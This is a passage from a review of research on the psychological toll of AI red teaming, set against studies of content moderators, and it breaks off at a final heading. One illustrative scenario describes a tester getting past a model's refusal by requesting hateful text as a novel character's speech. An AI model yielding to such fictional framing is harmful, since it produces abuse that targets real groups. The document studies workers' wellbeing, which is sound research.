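Gonzalez and Matias also advise strongly against comparing countries with scales that nobody has validated for that purpose. This applies to the contrast between the African moderators, who averaged 21.9 on the CORE-10, and those at Spence and DeMarco's company, who averaged 10.7. Abdelkadir and colleagues point out that a longer version of the scale works acceptably in Kenya, but their participants came from 12 countries. The two samples also differed in many ways besides geography. For example, most of the African participants had left the job. The current TikTok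 moderators among them are a fairer comparison, and their average of 17.2 was still much higher than the average at Spence and DeMarco's company.

### Whether more exposure means more distress

In all three CORE-10 surveys, the more often moderators saw distressing material, the more distress they reported. In the first, those who saw it daily scored 3.35 points higher than those who saw it less than once a month, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job. At the company, the daily group scored 4.68 points higher than those who saw it less than monthly or never. Abdelkadir and colleagues measured exposure on a seven-step scale from rare to several times a day, and distress rose by about 0.9 points with each step, or 5.4 points across the scale.

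At the company, moderators who saw distressing material weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often, and only those who saw it daily scored noticeably differently. If that pattern is real, reducing exposure from weekly to monthly would help little, while ending daily exposure might help a lot. But the weekly and monthly groups together had only 43 people, too few to be confident in this pattern.

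Gauthier and colleagues measured exposure in hours per day and found almost no link with symptoms. In the international sample, the link was weak for both PTSD (β = 0.09) and depression (β = 0.10), and neither result was statistically significant. The US sample gave similar results.

Their explanation is that participants' hours of exposure were too similar. Most people spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material. The most common answer was two hours in the international sample and three in the US one, possibly because employers limit the time. Spence and colleagues could compare daily exposure with rare exposure, whereas Gauthier and colleagues were mostly comparing two hours a day with four. Both results can be true if most of the harm comes from moving from rare to daily exposure. Few participants spent a whole working day on this material, so the study cannot show whether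 doing so would be more harmful.

The statistical model may also have hidden an effect of daily hours. Gauthier and colleagues included daily hours in the same model as the number of intrusive memories and the distress these caused. If longer hours lead to more intrusive memories, and those lead to PTSD, then comparing people with equally upsetting memories leaves out most of the harm from longer hours. The distress caused by the worst memory was the strongest work-related predictor (β = 0.49 for PTSD).

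A third possibility is that the Spence surveys exaggerate the effect. Respondents reported how often they saw something that the average person might find upsetting, and someone who is already anxious or depressed may notice and remember more such moments. Hours spent on a particular task are a more neutral measure, and the earlier study of US investigators, which counted days of viewing, also found no relation with symptoms. Frequent exposure probably contributes to distress, because three surveys of different workforces agree, but none of these studies can support a particular daily limit.

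### Working conditions and coping

In the first Spence survey, moderators' answers to three questions about their working life together accounted for about 23% of the variation in distress, while exposure accounted for less than 3%. Talking to colleagues about distressing material was associated with a distress score 3.83 points lower, and getting feedback on how the work helps users with one 3.08 points lower. Feeling bad about taking breaks was associated with a score 3.49 points higher.

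Adding the three answers to the model shrank the difference between daily and rare exposure from 3.35 points to 1.07, which was no longer statistically significant. This shows that moderators with daily exposure also tended to have less support, less feedback or more guilt. Spence and colleagues conclude that supportive colleagues and feedback lessen the effect of the material. That may be right, but they did not test whether exposure does less harm to moderators who have support than to those without it.

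This could happen in several ways. The teams that handle the worst material may also be the worst managed. Daily exposure may make people withdraw from colleagues, in which case the isolation is part of the harm. Distressed people may also find it harder to stop working without feeling guilty, and Spence and colleagues suggest that trouble disengaging from the work could be a symptom. The estimated effect of exposure shrank but did not disappear, and its 95% confidence interval, −1.41 to 3.55, still includes the original difference of 3.35 points.

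Gauthier and colleagues also found weaker links with working conditions. Moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellness had more depression in both samples (β = −0.16 and −0.32), but not more PTSD symptoms. In the international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more symptoms of both depression and PTSD. NDAs might therefore harm moderators by keeping them from talking, but the link could also arise because unhappy people confide less.

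The African moderators were under pressures that questions about colleagues or breaks would not reveal. Many had moved abroad for the job, and several of the 15 whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed said their work permits had expired while their employer delayed the paperwork. One said he was afraid whenever he saw a police officer. Others could not travel home to see their families. They also described low pay and software that tracked how busy they were. One moderator kept refreshing an empty queue to keep up his numbers. Some of the distress in this group may have come from being poor, watched and without valid papers, rather than from the material they reviewed.

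How people cope also predicts their symptoms. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who dealt with problems directly, for example by planning what to do, had less distress than those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or drinking. Gauthier and colleagues also found that avoidance predicted more symptoms in the international sample (β = 0.31 for PTSD and 0.30 for depression). Spence and DeMarco contradict themselves on emotion-focused coping, which includes seeking comfort from others. They first report that it went with lower distress and later that it went with higher, so their paper doesn't show whether it helps.

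The strongest predictor in Gauthier and colleagues' study was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I am a failure" (β = 0.67 for PTSD and 0.74 for depression in the international sample). This result is less informative than it looks, because such thoughts are close to being a symptom of depression, so questionnaire scores for the two will almost inevitably correlate.

In the US follow-up, negative thoughts and avoidance at the first assessment predicted PTSD and depression three months later, but working conditions and hours of exposure did not. This probably doesn't show which came first, because the models do not appear to have adjusted for how ill people already were at the start. People with many symptoms in the first month probably also had the negative thoughts that accompany them, and probably still had many symptoms in the fourth. The study could also easily have missed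 a real effect of working conditions, because it had about 40 participants at follow-up and fewer in the PTSD analysis.

This uncertainty matters to employers because training could help if avoidance and negative thinking cause the illness. If they are signs of illness, people would get training only after the harm, and changes to the work itself would matter more. Gauthier and colleagues recommend both training and changes to the work, and expect that red teamers could face a similar mix of repeated exposure, pressure and poor support.

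### Missing baselines and people who have left

None of these studies assessed people before they became moderators. Some moderators may already have been depressed, and the high rate of past depression in the US sample could include episodes from before the job. Moderation may also attract people with few other options, who have more to be distressed about. For some workers, it is unclear whether wellbeing fell or rose after they started. At Spence and DeMarco's company, 89 moderators had previously been in customer support, and half of them said their wellbeing had improved since the move.

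The opposite error arises because people who become ill are more likely to quit, so a survey of current staff misses the worst cases and makes the job look safer than it is. This could explain why Spence and colleagues found no relation between distress and time in the job, since moderators who have lasted five years may be the ones who could bear the work.

Of these researchers, only Abdelkadir and colleagues deliberately included former moderators, who made up 83 of their 134 participants. Across the whole group, 55% scored above 20, and over a third were in the severe range. Among TikTok moderators, the 34 who had left averaged 21.1 and the 44 who were still working averaged 17.2. People who had left longer ago did not appear to be less distressed.

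The researchers interpret this difference as permanent trauma. Their interviews partly support that, since former moderators described flashbacks and a fear of strangers. But the same difference would appear if the most distressed people had been the first to leave. Unemployment also plays a part, because former moderators with another job scored about four points lower than those without one. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, which may attract people with grievances, and they left out current Meta moderators to protect them from scrutiny by their employer. The 55% is therefore not an estimate for African moderators in general, but it does show that many people are still distressed after the work has stopped.

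The best way to separate these explanations is to follow the same people from the start. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) did this with 311 moderators at TaskUs, a vendor that also employs the researchers. On a scale from 10 to 50, average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose slightly. TaskUs screens applicants for psychological suitability and offered all of these moderators a resilience programme, so the results may not apply to vendors that do neither.

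People had already been in the job for about two months on average at the first measurement, so it is not a true baseline either. Only 131 of the 311 had data at the last point. Some had left, some had started too late to reach it, and others may have skipped the survey, but the researchers do not know how many belong to each group. Judging by the published averages, the missing 180 started with somewhat more secondary traumatic stress than the other 131 (about 21.8 against 20.2), and the gap had widened slightly by the second survey. Among the 131, the average rose by about one point, which was not statistically significant. The average for the whole group may therefore have stayed flat partly because people who were doing worse dropped out of the data.

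## What changes when the tester has to provoke the harmful material

Red teamers have to imagine a harm and play someone who wants it, and they succeed when the model produces it. Pendse and colleagues argue that this "interactional labour" can injure people in ways that content moderation mostly does not. Besides secondary traumatic stress, they expect testers to experience guilt, shame and trouble separating themselves from the role.

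Pendse and colleagues begin with people who take an active part in violence. Soldiers who killed have more PTSD symptoms than soldiers who did not, and slaughterhouse workers who kill animals also have psychological problems. The researchers explain this with two theories, moral injury and self-discrepancy, in which people suffer because of what they have done or what they conclude about themselves.

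Some red teamers report guilt, even though they hurt nobody and know that they are dealing with a machine. To explain this, Pendse and colleagues cite *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006), which found that people became stressed while giving pretend electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They also compare red teamers to actors, some of whom have trouble shedding a role. The explanation depends on how well these comparisons hold.

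### Moral injury and self-discrepancy

Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. Litz, Stein and colleagues developed the idea in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (2009) because PTSD treatments focused on fear, while some veterans suffered mainly from what they had done or seen. They proposed a working model rather than a new diagnosis.

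In the model, a person does or sees something that clashes with their moral beliefs, and then has to make sense of it. Guilt concerns a particular act and often leads people to make amends. Shame is a judgement on the whole self, which makes people hide and generally does more damage to mental health. A soldier who blames the extraordinary demands of war can see the act as part of an otherwise decent life, but one who blames a permanent flaw in his character tends to withdraw, and so never finds out that other people might still accept him.

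A tester who writes racist abuse can attribute it to the assignment, but that explanation may become harder to believe if the tester is unusually good at writing it. NDAs could make things worse by preventing testers from describing their work to friends who might tell them it was justified. Both points are inferences from a model that Litz and colleagues built for events that "severely and abruptly" contradict a person's moral expectations. A routine request to write nasty prompts is not obviously such an event, although their definition also covers "subtle acts" that seem wrong only on reflection.

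In *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat* (2018), a study of US veterans, shame was associated with PTSD and depression but guilt was not. Testers' guilt about a particular prompt may therefore be less worrying than shame, the feeling that they are bad people.

Red teamers could also suffer moral injury under an older definition by Jonathan Shay. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* (2025) quotes his account of a "betrayal of what's right" by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. This could fit a red teamer who reports a dangerous flaw and then watches the developer release the model without fixing it. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teamers find ever get fixed. The flaw could harm real users, so the tester could be distressed without feeling guilty about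 the test.

The other theory, from *Self-Discrepancy* (Higgins, 1987), distinguishes the qualities people believe they have (the actual self) from those they hope to have (the ideal self) and those they think it is their duty to have (the ought self). Under this theory, people should feel guilt and self-contempt when they fall short of their own sense of duty, and shame when they fall short of what someone close to them hopes for. A gap is more likely to hurt when the person has been reminded of it often or recently. A red teamer who believes in being kind and spends every day writing cruel messages would be reminded constantly. But the work creates no gap as long as the tester thinks of the cruelty as part of the role.

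Mason, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Discrepancy Theory as a Transdiagnostic Framework*, combined 70 studies and found a small-to-medium link between such gaps and psychological problems. They found less support for the particular pairings that Higgins proposed. Falling short of the ideal self had the stronger link with both depression and anxiety, although the theory ties anxiety to the ought self. The studies measured the gaps and the symptoms at the same time, and depression can itself give people a low opinion of themselves. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect distress in testers who dislike what the work has made of them, but it is a poor basis for predicting which emotion they will feel.

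### Veterans and slaughterhouse workers

Litz and colleagues review several studies in which killing predicted PTSD symptoms better than other measures of combat. In one, Vietnam veterans who had killed during light combat had more symptoms than veterans who had been through heavy combat without killing. Maguen and colleagues linked killing in Iraq to PTSD symptoms, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems, after adjusting for combat exposure.

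That adjustment was crude. According to *Disarming Ex-Combatants' Minds* (2019), which summarises the Iraq study, the researchers measured the combat exposure of 2,797 soldiers by asking only whether they had been injured, had seen dead bodies and had witnessed a killing. Soldiers who gave the same answers could have seen very different amounts of fighting, and those who saw more were probably more likely to kill. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders* (2012), a study of German veterans of the Second World War, raises the same problem. It also suggests that people who come to find violence appealing are less likely to become ill.

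Most soldiers do not develop these problems. *Types of decorations* gives estimates of 5% to 25% for the share who feel shame, guilt, anger or betrayal because of a deployment. *Treating Traumatized Offenders and Veterans by Means of Narrative Exposure Therapy* (2015) mentions studies of former combatants and child soldiers that found little trauma-related suffering. Taking part in violence therefore does not reliably make people ill, even when someone has really died.

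Research on veterans also suggests what moral injury would look like in red teamers. Veterans exposed to atrocities tend to have intrusive memories and avoid reminders, but they are not especially on guard or easily startled. Litz and colleagues think those last two symptoms come from fear for one's own life. Pendse and colleagues list hypervigilance among red teamers' complaints, which fits secondary traumatic stress better than moral injury.

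A red teamer whose main problem is guilt might also have trouble getting a PTSD diagnosis. DSM-5 does not explicitly count harming or killing others as a qualifying exposure, even for soldiers, as *Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health* (2021) points out.

Slaughterhouse workers are in one respect a better comparison than soldiers, because they aren't being shot at. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which these workers had PTSD symptoms, intrusive thoughts and higher rates of depression and anxiety, which they connect with killing animals. But slaughterhouse jobs are often dangerous and badly paid, which could explain some of the depression, and the animals are real. Neither comparison can show how people are affected by harming imaginary victims.

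### The virtual version of Milgram's experiment

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% of the 40 volunteers went up to the maximum, 450 volts, and almost all showed signs of distress. Slater and colleagues rebuilt the experiment at University College London with a computer-generated woman in the stranger's place, to find out whether people who knew she was not real would still react as if she were.

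The 34 participants wore 3D glasses in a room with images projected onto the walls and floor. They read lists of words to the woman, and for each of her 20 wrong answers they were supposed to turn up the voltage and press a button. Twenty-three participants could see and hear her throughout. She showed growing discomfort, protested that she wanted to stop, and near the end slumped forward and stopped responding. The other 11 saw her only during a brief introduction. After that, her answers appeared as text, and she never protested.

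| | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Wanted to stop at some point | 12 | 1 |
| Self-reported bodily signs of stress, median before and after | 7.6 and 14.8 | 12.1 and 17.4 (not a significant rise) |
| Average heart rate at rest, early in the test and late in the test | 70, 74 and 78 | 78, 82 and 79 |
| Median wait before continuing when she did not answer the 28th question | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

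People who could see and hear the woman often treated her as real. Eight repeated the 28th question when she did not answer, and two admitted they had stressed the correct words to help her. Some said they had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. This part of the experiment supports Pendse and colleagues, because it shows that people can feel uncomfortable about hurting someone they know to be artificial.

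The text-only group is more relevant to most red teaming, and its results are much weaker. Pendse and colleagues write that these participants still had significant physiological stress responses. Their heart rates rose at first but were close to the resting level by the end of the test. Their skin conductance, which increases with sweating, also rose. But any kind of arousal can raise it, and reading aloud while operating a buzzing machine might be enough.

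However, this condition was a mild imitation of red teaming. The woman gave one-word answers and never complained, whereas a red teamer may get a page of vivid abuse. Slater and colleagues say they do not know what would have happened if she had protested in text, or whether her voice alone would have upset people. Red teamers who test speaking models might react more like the people who saw and heard her, but nobody seems to have tested this.

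The computer-generated woman in the experiment was also the victim, whereas testers usually ask a model for abuse aimed at somebody else. The experiment most closely resembles red teaming when testers threaten or bully the model itself and it responds as if they had hurt it.

The experiment does not show that harming virtual characters can cause "extended states of distress", although Pendse and colleagues present it as evidence of this. The test lasted about ten minutes, and afterwards the woman reappeared and said she was fine. The experimenters took care that any distress would pass quickly, and they report no follow-up. A faster heartbeat is a normal reaction to an unpleasant task, and the experiment cannot show whether months of such tasks would make anyone ill.

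### Actors and undercover police

The comparison with actors concerns the blurred sense of self. Pendse and colleagues cite the researcher Mark Seton, who coined the term "post-dramatic stress" for what some actors experience after a role. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer in medical training began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Others had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistook a character's thoughts for their own. These reports don't show how common such experiences are.

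The actors who took on their patients' symptoms were playing people who suffer, so they resemble a red teamer who writes as a suicidal teenager more than one who writes as a terrorist. Pendse and colleagues, however, apply the comparison mainly to malicious roles. Actors also use their voices and bodies and may play the same person for months, while most red teamers type and may change character several times an hour. Gillespie and colleagues compare red teamers with undercover police, some of whom experience a "loss of self", but these officers may have to stay in their role around the clock among people who could hurt them.

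Some content moderators have adopted the fringe views they kept reading, according to work that Pendse and colleagues cite, so role-play may not be necessary for this kind of change. If reading alone can do this, red teaming might add to the effect without causing a separate kind of injury. Pendse and colleagues recommend the exercises that actors use to leave a role behind, which could be worth trying even if role-play does not cause a distinct injury.

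### What may protect red teamers

A red teamer who obtains a violent story has hurt nobody. Testers usually know what kind of material to expect, and many can pause or switch subjects, although contractors with a quota have less freedom. The work also has a protective purpose, since the developer can use the result to stop other people from obtaining the same thing. In Litz and colleagues' model, this should help, because testers can attribute their behaviour to the job instead of their own character.

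Soldiers have a purpose too, along with orders, training and comrades who did the same things. Litz and colleagues think these help most soldiers live with what they did, but some begin to struggle after they leave the military and its values behind. A red-team contractor who finishes a project and loses touch with the team might struggle in a similar way.

Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, came close to testing how purpose affects stress. They had 40 male students give shocks to a virtual young man. Beforehand, some wrote about what was good about science and what they had in common with scientists, while the others answered the same questions about being students. Self-reported bodily stress rose by an average of 15.8 points in the science group and 28.7 points in the other group.

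This suggests that believing in the work protects people, but both averages are so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance. The science group also hesitated longer before the last shocks, so if they were calmer, it was probably not because they cared less about the young man.

### What may make red teaming worse

Red teamers often get better results by drawing on their own lives. Pendse and colleagues quote a participant at the 2023 DEF CON event who recommended using "your own experience to attack the system". Someone who has lived with racist abuse knows which insults hurt and which polite phrases carry the same message. To use that knowledge, the tester has to recall the abuse, write it down and read what the model adds to it. When the material is tied to a person's own past, more things in everyday life could also set off an intrusive memory.

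This burden probably falls unevenly. Gillespie and colleagues warn that companies may rely unfairly on minority employees to test for discrimination, and that asking people to elaborate on their own marginalisation can become exploitative. A diverse team finds more problems, but testing for racism may do the most harm to the people who contribute most to it.

The job also rewards qualities that people dislike in themselves. One red teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Moderators succeed by removing harmful material, whereas red teamers succeed by producing it, and they receive praise for thinking of something their colleagues had not. Some people will enjoy this as a puzzle, but for those who see their ideas as a sign of their character, every success could make the shame worse.

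### The same hateful text in two jobs

A moderator might find a paragraph in her queue that compares the refugees in a small town to vermin and urges the residents to drive them out. She would read it once, delete it and move on.

A red teamer gets almost the same paragraph from a model. He has spent the morning reading real posts by an anti-immigrant group to learn how its members write. The model refuses his first requests, so he asks for a speech by a character in a novel, and it complies. He scores the speech for severity, notes what worked and tries other versions of the request to see how reliable the trick is.

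| | Moderator | Red teamer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The next item could be anything | He knows the subject, but not how bad the text will be |
| Authorship | A stranger wrote it | The model wrote it at his request, using some of his ideas |
| Control | She decides whether it stays up, but the queue sets the subject and pace | He chooses the tactics and can often pause |
| Repetition | She reads it once, then many unrelated posts | He reads dozens of versions, and more after each repair |

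The red teamer probably benefits from having more warning and control than the moderator, judging by the research on investigators and analysts. He may be worse off for having prompted the text himself, because he can blame only himself, the model and his employer, while the moderator can blame the stranger. But only her text is a real threat that the town's refugees may have read. Reading many versions might dull the effect of the words or fix them in his memory. If he once came to the country as a refugee himself, his advantages may help him little.

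Moderation and red teaming may therefore differ more in the kind of distress they cause than in the amount. Moderators might become afraid of other people, whereas red teamers might become ashamed of themselves. A survey of red teamers that used only questionnaires designed for moderators could miss that shame, or record it as general distress without showing its cause.

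## What is known about red teamers themselves

Researchers have asked very few red teamers about their mental health. By 2024 few researchers, if any, had studied red teaming itself, according to *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, whose signatories included the people leading red teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft. The direct evidence now consists mainly of three studies and some personal testimony. In one study, nine of the survey respondents were red teamers. Another included 324 red teamers, but its published wellbeing scores come from people doing a different task.

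### Crowdworkers who enjoyed the work

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports the most reassuring results, from Anthropic's early project with crowdworkers. Anthropic recruited 307 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, both online freelance platforms. From November 2021 to June 2022, they chatted with AI models by text and tried to make the models say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to make its models less harmful.

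Ganguli and colleagues worried that the task might hurt people, so they read research on content moderation and interviewed professionals who had worked on worker safety at large technology companies. The instructions warned workers about the kinds of material they might see and told them to stay within their own tolerance. No topic was compulsory. Anthropic also suggested taking breaks, limiting time on the task and switching to less harmful work in between. Its ethical review of the project was informal and internal.

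Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, enough to earn California's minimum wage of $15 or slightly more. Upwork workers got $20 an hour. The professionals had recommended paying for time, because quotas add to the stress of the material, but the Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the set. They therefore earned nothing during breaks, including the walks they were advised to take.

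Ganguli and colleagues report that the red teamers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. However, the wellbeing ratings they published come from a follow-up task, in which Upwork workers read 1,000 of the conversations and judged how well the attacks had succeeded. Fifteen of these reviewers gave 49 answers to an optional wellbeing survey. Some of them may also have red-teamed, but the questions were about reviewing, so Pendse and colleagues are wrong to describe this as a survey of red teamers.

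The reviewers rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Their average ratings were 1.73 for attentive and 1.33 for active, but 0.31 for upset and 0.24 each for ashamed and afraid. One wrote that the tasks were "so fun". The ratings for negative feelings were low even though Anthropic considered this the riskier task, since reviewers had to read conversations they had not helped to write. Anthropic also gave the reviewers more protection. They could preview and skip conversations, and use a chat channel to talk to each other and to the researchers.

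The survey covered only how the tasks people had just completed made them feel, not sleep or intrusive memories, and nobody checked on the workers months later. The researchers sent it through the same chat channel, which may have discouraged complaints to the people providing the work. Reviewers who disliked the material could also leave and stop answering. Averages can also hide one person's distress. The score of 0.31 for upset could mean that many people were slightly upset now and then, or that one person chose the top of the scale or close to it four times while everyone else chose zero.

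The red teamers' exposure was also small. About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 conversations each. If they held ten conversations an hour, each spent about 60 hours on the work over as much as eight months. Red teamers considered only about 35% of their attempts successful, and some relied on a simple formula, such as asking for insulting words that begin with a particular letter. The study is fair evidence that people who choose their own topics can do a modest amount of text-based red teaming without being upset at the time, but it is a poor guide to a full-time job in 2026 that also involves images, voice and video.

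### Reports of guilt and nightmares

Pendse and colleagues describe red teamers in much worse condition. They write that red teamers report moral injury, guilt, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and symptoms of PTSD. They cite a newspaper article and *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, surveyed 67 of these workers and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming. Most of these red teamers also moderated content or labelled data, so any symptoms could have come from that work. Only four survey respondents and one interviewee did nothing but red teaming.

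| | 9 red teamers | All 67 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the material per week | Median of 15 hours | 61.2% spent 30 to 40 hours |
| Unbroken time with it per day | Median of 1.5 hours | Median of 3.5 hours |
| Encountered hate speech | 8 | 52 (77.6%) |
| Encountered material on self-harm | 8 | 52 (77.6%) |
| Encountered misinformation | 8 | 35 (52.2%) |
| Used professional support | 5 | 48 (71.6%) |
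| Sleep quality, from 1 to 5 | No separate figure | Average of 3.46 |
| Nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts, on a 7-point scale | No separate figure | Average of 2.56 |

Zhang and colleagues asked about nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts in a single question, and describe them as rare. They did not measure PTSD. Two respondents described guilt and intrusive thoughts outside working hours, and another said the job was "scarring [their] brain for money", but the researchers don't identify any of the three as red teamers. The list that Pendse and colleagues give therefore consists largely of complaints from content workers in general. Some red teamers may well have had these symptoms, but *AURA* doesn't show how many.

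The evidence for guilt is more specific to red teaming. One interviewee had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people there write, and bring that language back to the team. Another liked to work from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". That remark fits the theory that provoking the material adds its own kind of distress, since testers who use a list read the same material but don't write the prompts themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves, but do not say how many people told them this.

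They later presented their list of problems to 14 content workers in workshops. Moral injury was among the three problems participants were least inclined to recognise. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only one of the 14 described themselves as a volunteer AI tester and none as a paid one.

Other red teamers were not much affected. One hadn't felt bad enough to use the support services. Another, who red-teamed only occasionally, said a walk or a game of Tetris was enough after a disturbing image, but thought anyone doing the work for six and a half hours a day should have to play Tetris. Across all 67 respondents, sleep was worse among people who spent more hours a week with the material (r = 0.36) and among those who worked longer without a break (r = 0.43). The red teamers' shorter hours may therefore have protected them, although poor sleep may also lead to longer hours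 by making people work more slowly.

The people in the sample are probably healthier than the workforce as a whole. Zhang and colleagues recruited through technology companies, vendors and personal referrals, and they warn that they may have reached mainly people who had stayed in the work. They also left out volunteers and crowdworkers.

The newspaper article is a first-person account by Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had red-teamed AI systems, in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024. In a passage that Pendse and colleagues quote, they expect to remember a "dead face swinging from the hand fisted in its hair" for far too long. They write that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". This is the clearest testimony that what red teamers see can stay with them. But the article can't show how common the experience is, because unaffected red teamers have little reason to write to a newspaper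 about it.

### Support and pressure at work

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eight were company or institute staff who red-teamed, three of them alongside engineering jobs. Five were university researchers, two worked for outside contractors, and the remaining two were a product manager and an expert in risk management. More than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women. The interviewers asked how participants reacted to harmful output and how their organisations protected their mental health, but did not use a symptom questionnaire.

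According to Ren and colleagues, most companies offered no formal psychological support. One contractor said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". A participant felt responsible for harming colleagues and said that everyone just tried to stay strong. A university researcher compared long sessions of labelling harmful content to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two. He was complaining about the repetition, which moderators and data labellers also face. Ren and colleagues conclude that this work carries greater psychological risks than ordinary software testing, but they base this on what some participants said, not on a comparison, and they do not report how many of the 17 participants were distressed.

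One of the two women worked for an e-commerce company where testing AI-generated pornography had gradually passed from men to women. A male colleague, who has since resigned, told her that the material affected his sex life, and a manager thought it was bad for the men's health. Men who objected moved to other tasks or left. Managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit. This is one person's account, and partly secondhand, but it illustrates how a survey can miss the harm. A survey of that team after the change would have missed the men who found the work hardest. Nothing in the account suggests that the material affected the women less, and they may only have been less willing or less able to refuse.

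Some of the strain described in these interviews came from working conditions rather than disturbing material. Red teams were small and often junior. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system, and another red team was made up of four part-time interns. One contractor said his boss had hinted that they should let the defenders win. Another was testing a weather-forecasting system when his team found a way to switch off its sensors. The leadership was furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

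That case resembles Shay's idea of moral injury as a betrayal by someone in authority, although Ren and colleagues do not report that the contractor felt betrayed or ashamed. The case suggests that people who only do technical testing, and never see a violent image, could still have a stressful job.

Access to support was much better in Zhang and colleagues' survey, where all 67 respondents said they could get professional help. This may be because Zhang and colleagues recruited through companies willing to pass on a survey about wellbeing, while Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and personal contacts. Even in the better-supported group, one interviewee said the wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors".

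Five of the nine red teamers in that survey had used professional support, also a lower rate than in the whole sample. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to how new the role was, but the gap is too small to need an explanation. At the same rate as everyone else, six or seven of the nine would have used it.

Microsoft's AI red team acknowledges that its members may see disproportionate amounts of disturbing AI-generated material. It argues that testers need mental health support and the ability to stop when necessary. The team has not said how many of its members have used such support or become ill.

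### How far findings about moderators carry over

Because there is so little direct evidence, claims about red teamers often depend on studies of other workers, and it isn't always obvious who those workers are. For example, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group at OpenAI that looks through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. One woman who did this work felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. These workers review what real people have written, often about real suffering, so their work is closer to content moderation than to red teaming.

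How well the findings about moderators apply to red teamers depends on several features of the work.

The difference between how much harmful material red teamers and content moderators see may be smaller than it first appears. The red teamers' median of 15 hours a week is three hours per working day, and the moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' international sample also averaged three hours a day on potentially distressing material. But red teamers spend part of that time writing prompts and reading refusals, so they probably see fewer harmful items per hour. The surveys of moderators found the most distress among those who saw distressing material every day. That result is relevant to someone who red-teams daily, but not to a crowdworker who works 60 hours over eight months. Volumes may also have grown since 2023, when Zhang and colleagues did their survey and red teaming was not yet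 an established full-time job. Two of their interviewees already worried about rising demand.

Most red teamers in these studies worked with text. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, eight of the nine worked with text and six with images. In Ren and colleagues' study, 12 of the 15 people in the main round of interviews worked primarily with text models, eight tested image models, two tested video and two tested audio. Content moderators see many more photographs and videos, which are probably more upsetting than text, although written descriptions can also cause intrusive memories. Studies of moderators may therefore overstate the risk of testing a chatbot, but they should be a better guide to the risk of testing an image or video model.

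Red teamers usually know that the model invented the scene in front of them, whereas a moderator who sees an assault on video knows that it probably happened to someone. Generated pictures also tend to provoke a somewhat weaker reaction than real ones. Knowing that a scene is invented should reduce fear of the outside world more than it reduces disgust or shame. But this difference from moderation disappears whenever red teamers study real material to prepare, as the interviewee who read white supremacist blogs had to.

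Control over the work varies more among red teamers than among moderators. Anthropic's crowdworkers could avoid any subject they disliked, but a participant in Ren and colleagues' study had to monitor an assigned quarter of a list of forbidden keywords, and the women at the e-commerce company ended up handling the pornography. US police investigators with more control over their work had fewer symptoms, so red teamers whose employers assign their subjects may not respond as cheerfully as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

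The tentative link between moderators' secrecy and their symptoms could also apply to red teamers, because both groups often work under NDAs. Some of the silence is voluntary, though, and removing NDAs would not end it. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees compared seeking comfort from family to exposing them to second-hand smoke.

**Employment status.** Several large surveys have included content moderators who work for vendors, but research has included almost no red teamers in the same position. More than three-quarters of Zhang and colleagues' respondents were full-time employees, and Ren and colleagues interviewed only two people from outside contractors. Findings about moderators' low pay, job insecurity and surveillance are therefore the best available guide to what red-team contractors might face, but they can't show how many contractors work under such conditions.

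These features make moderators a reasonable comparison for a contractor who tests image or video models all week and cannot choose the subject. They are a poor comparison for an invited expert who spends 20 hours on a text model, and a worse one for someone who only does security testing. Even for the contractor, the comparison is more useful for identifying likely problems than for predicting how common they are.

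### What it would take to measure the harm

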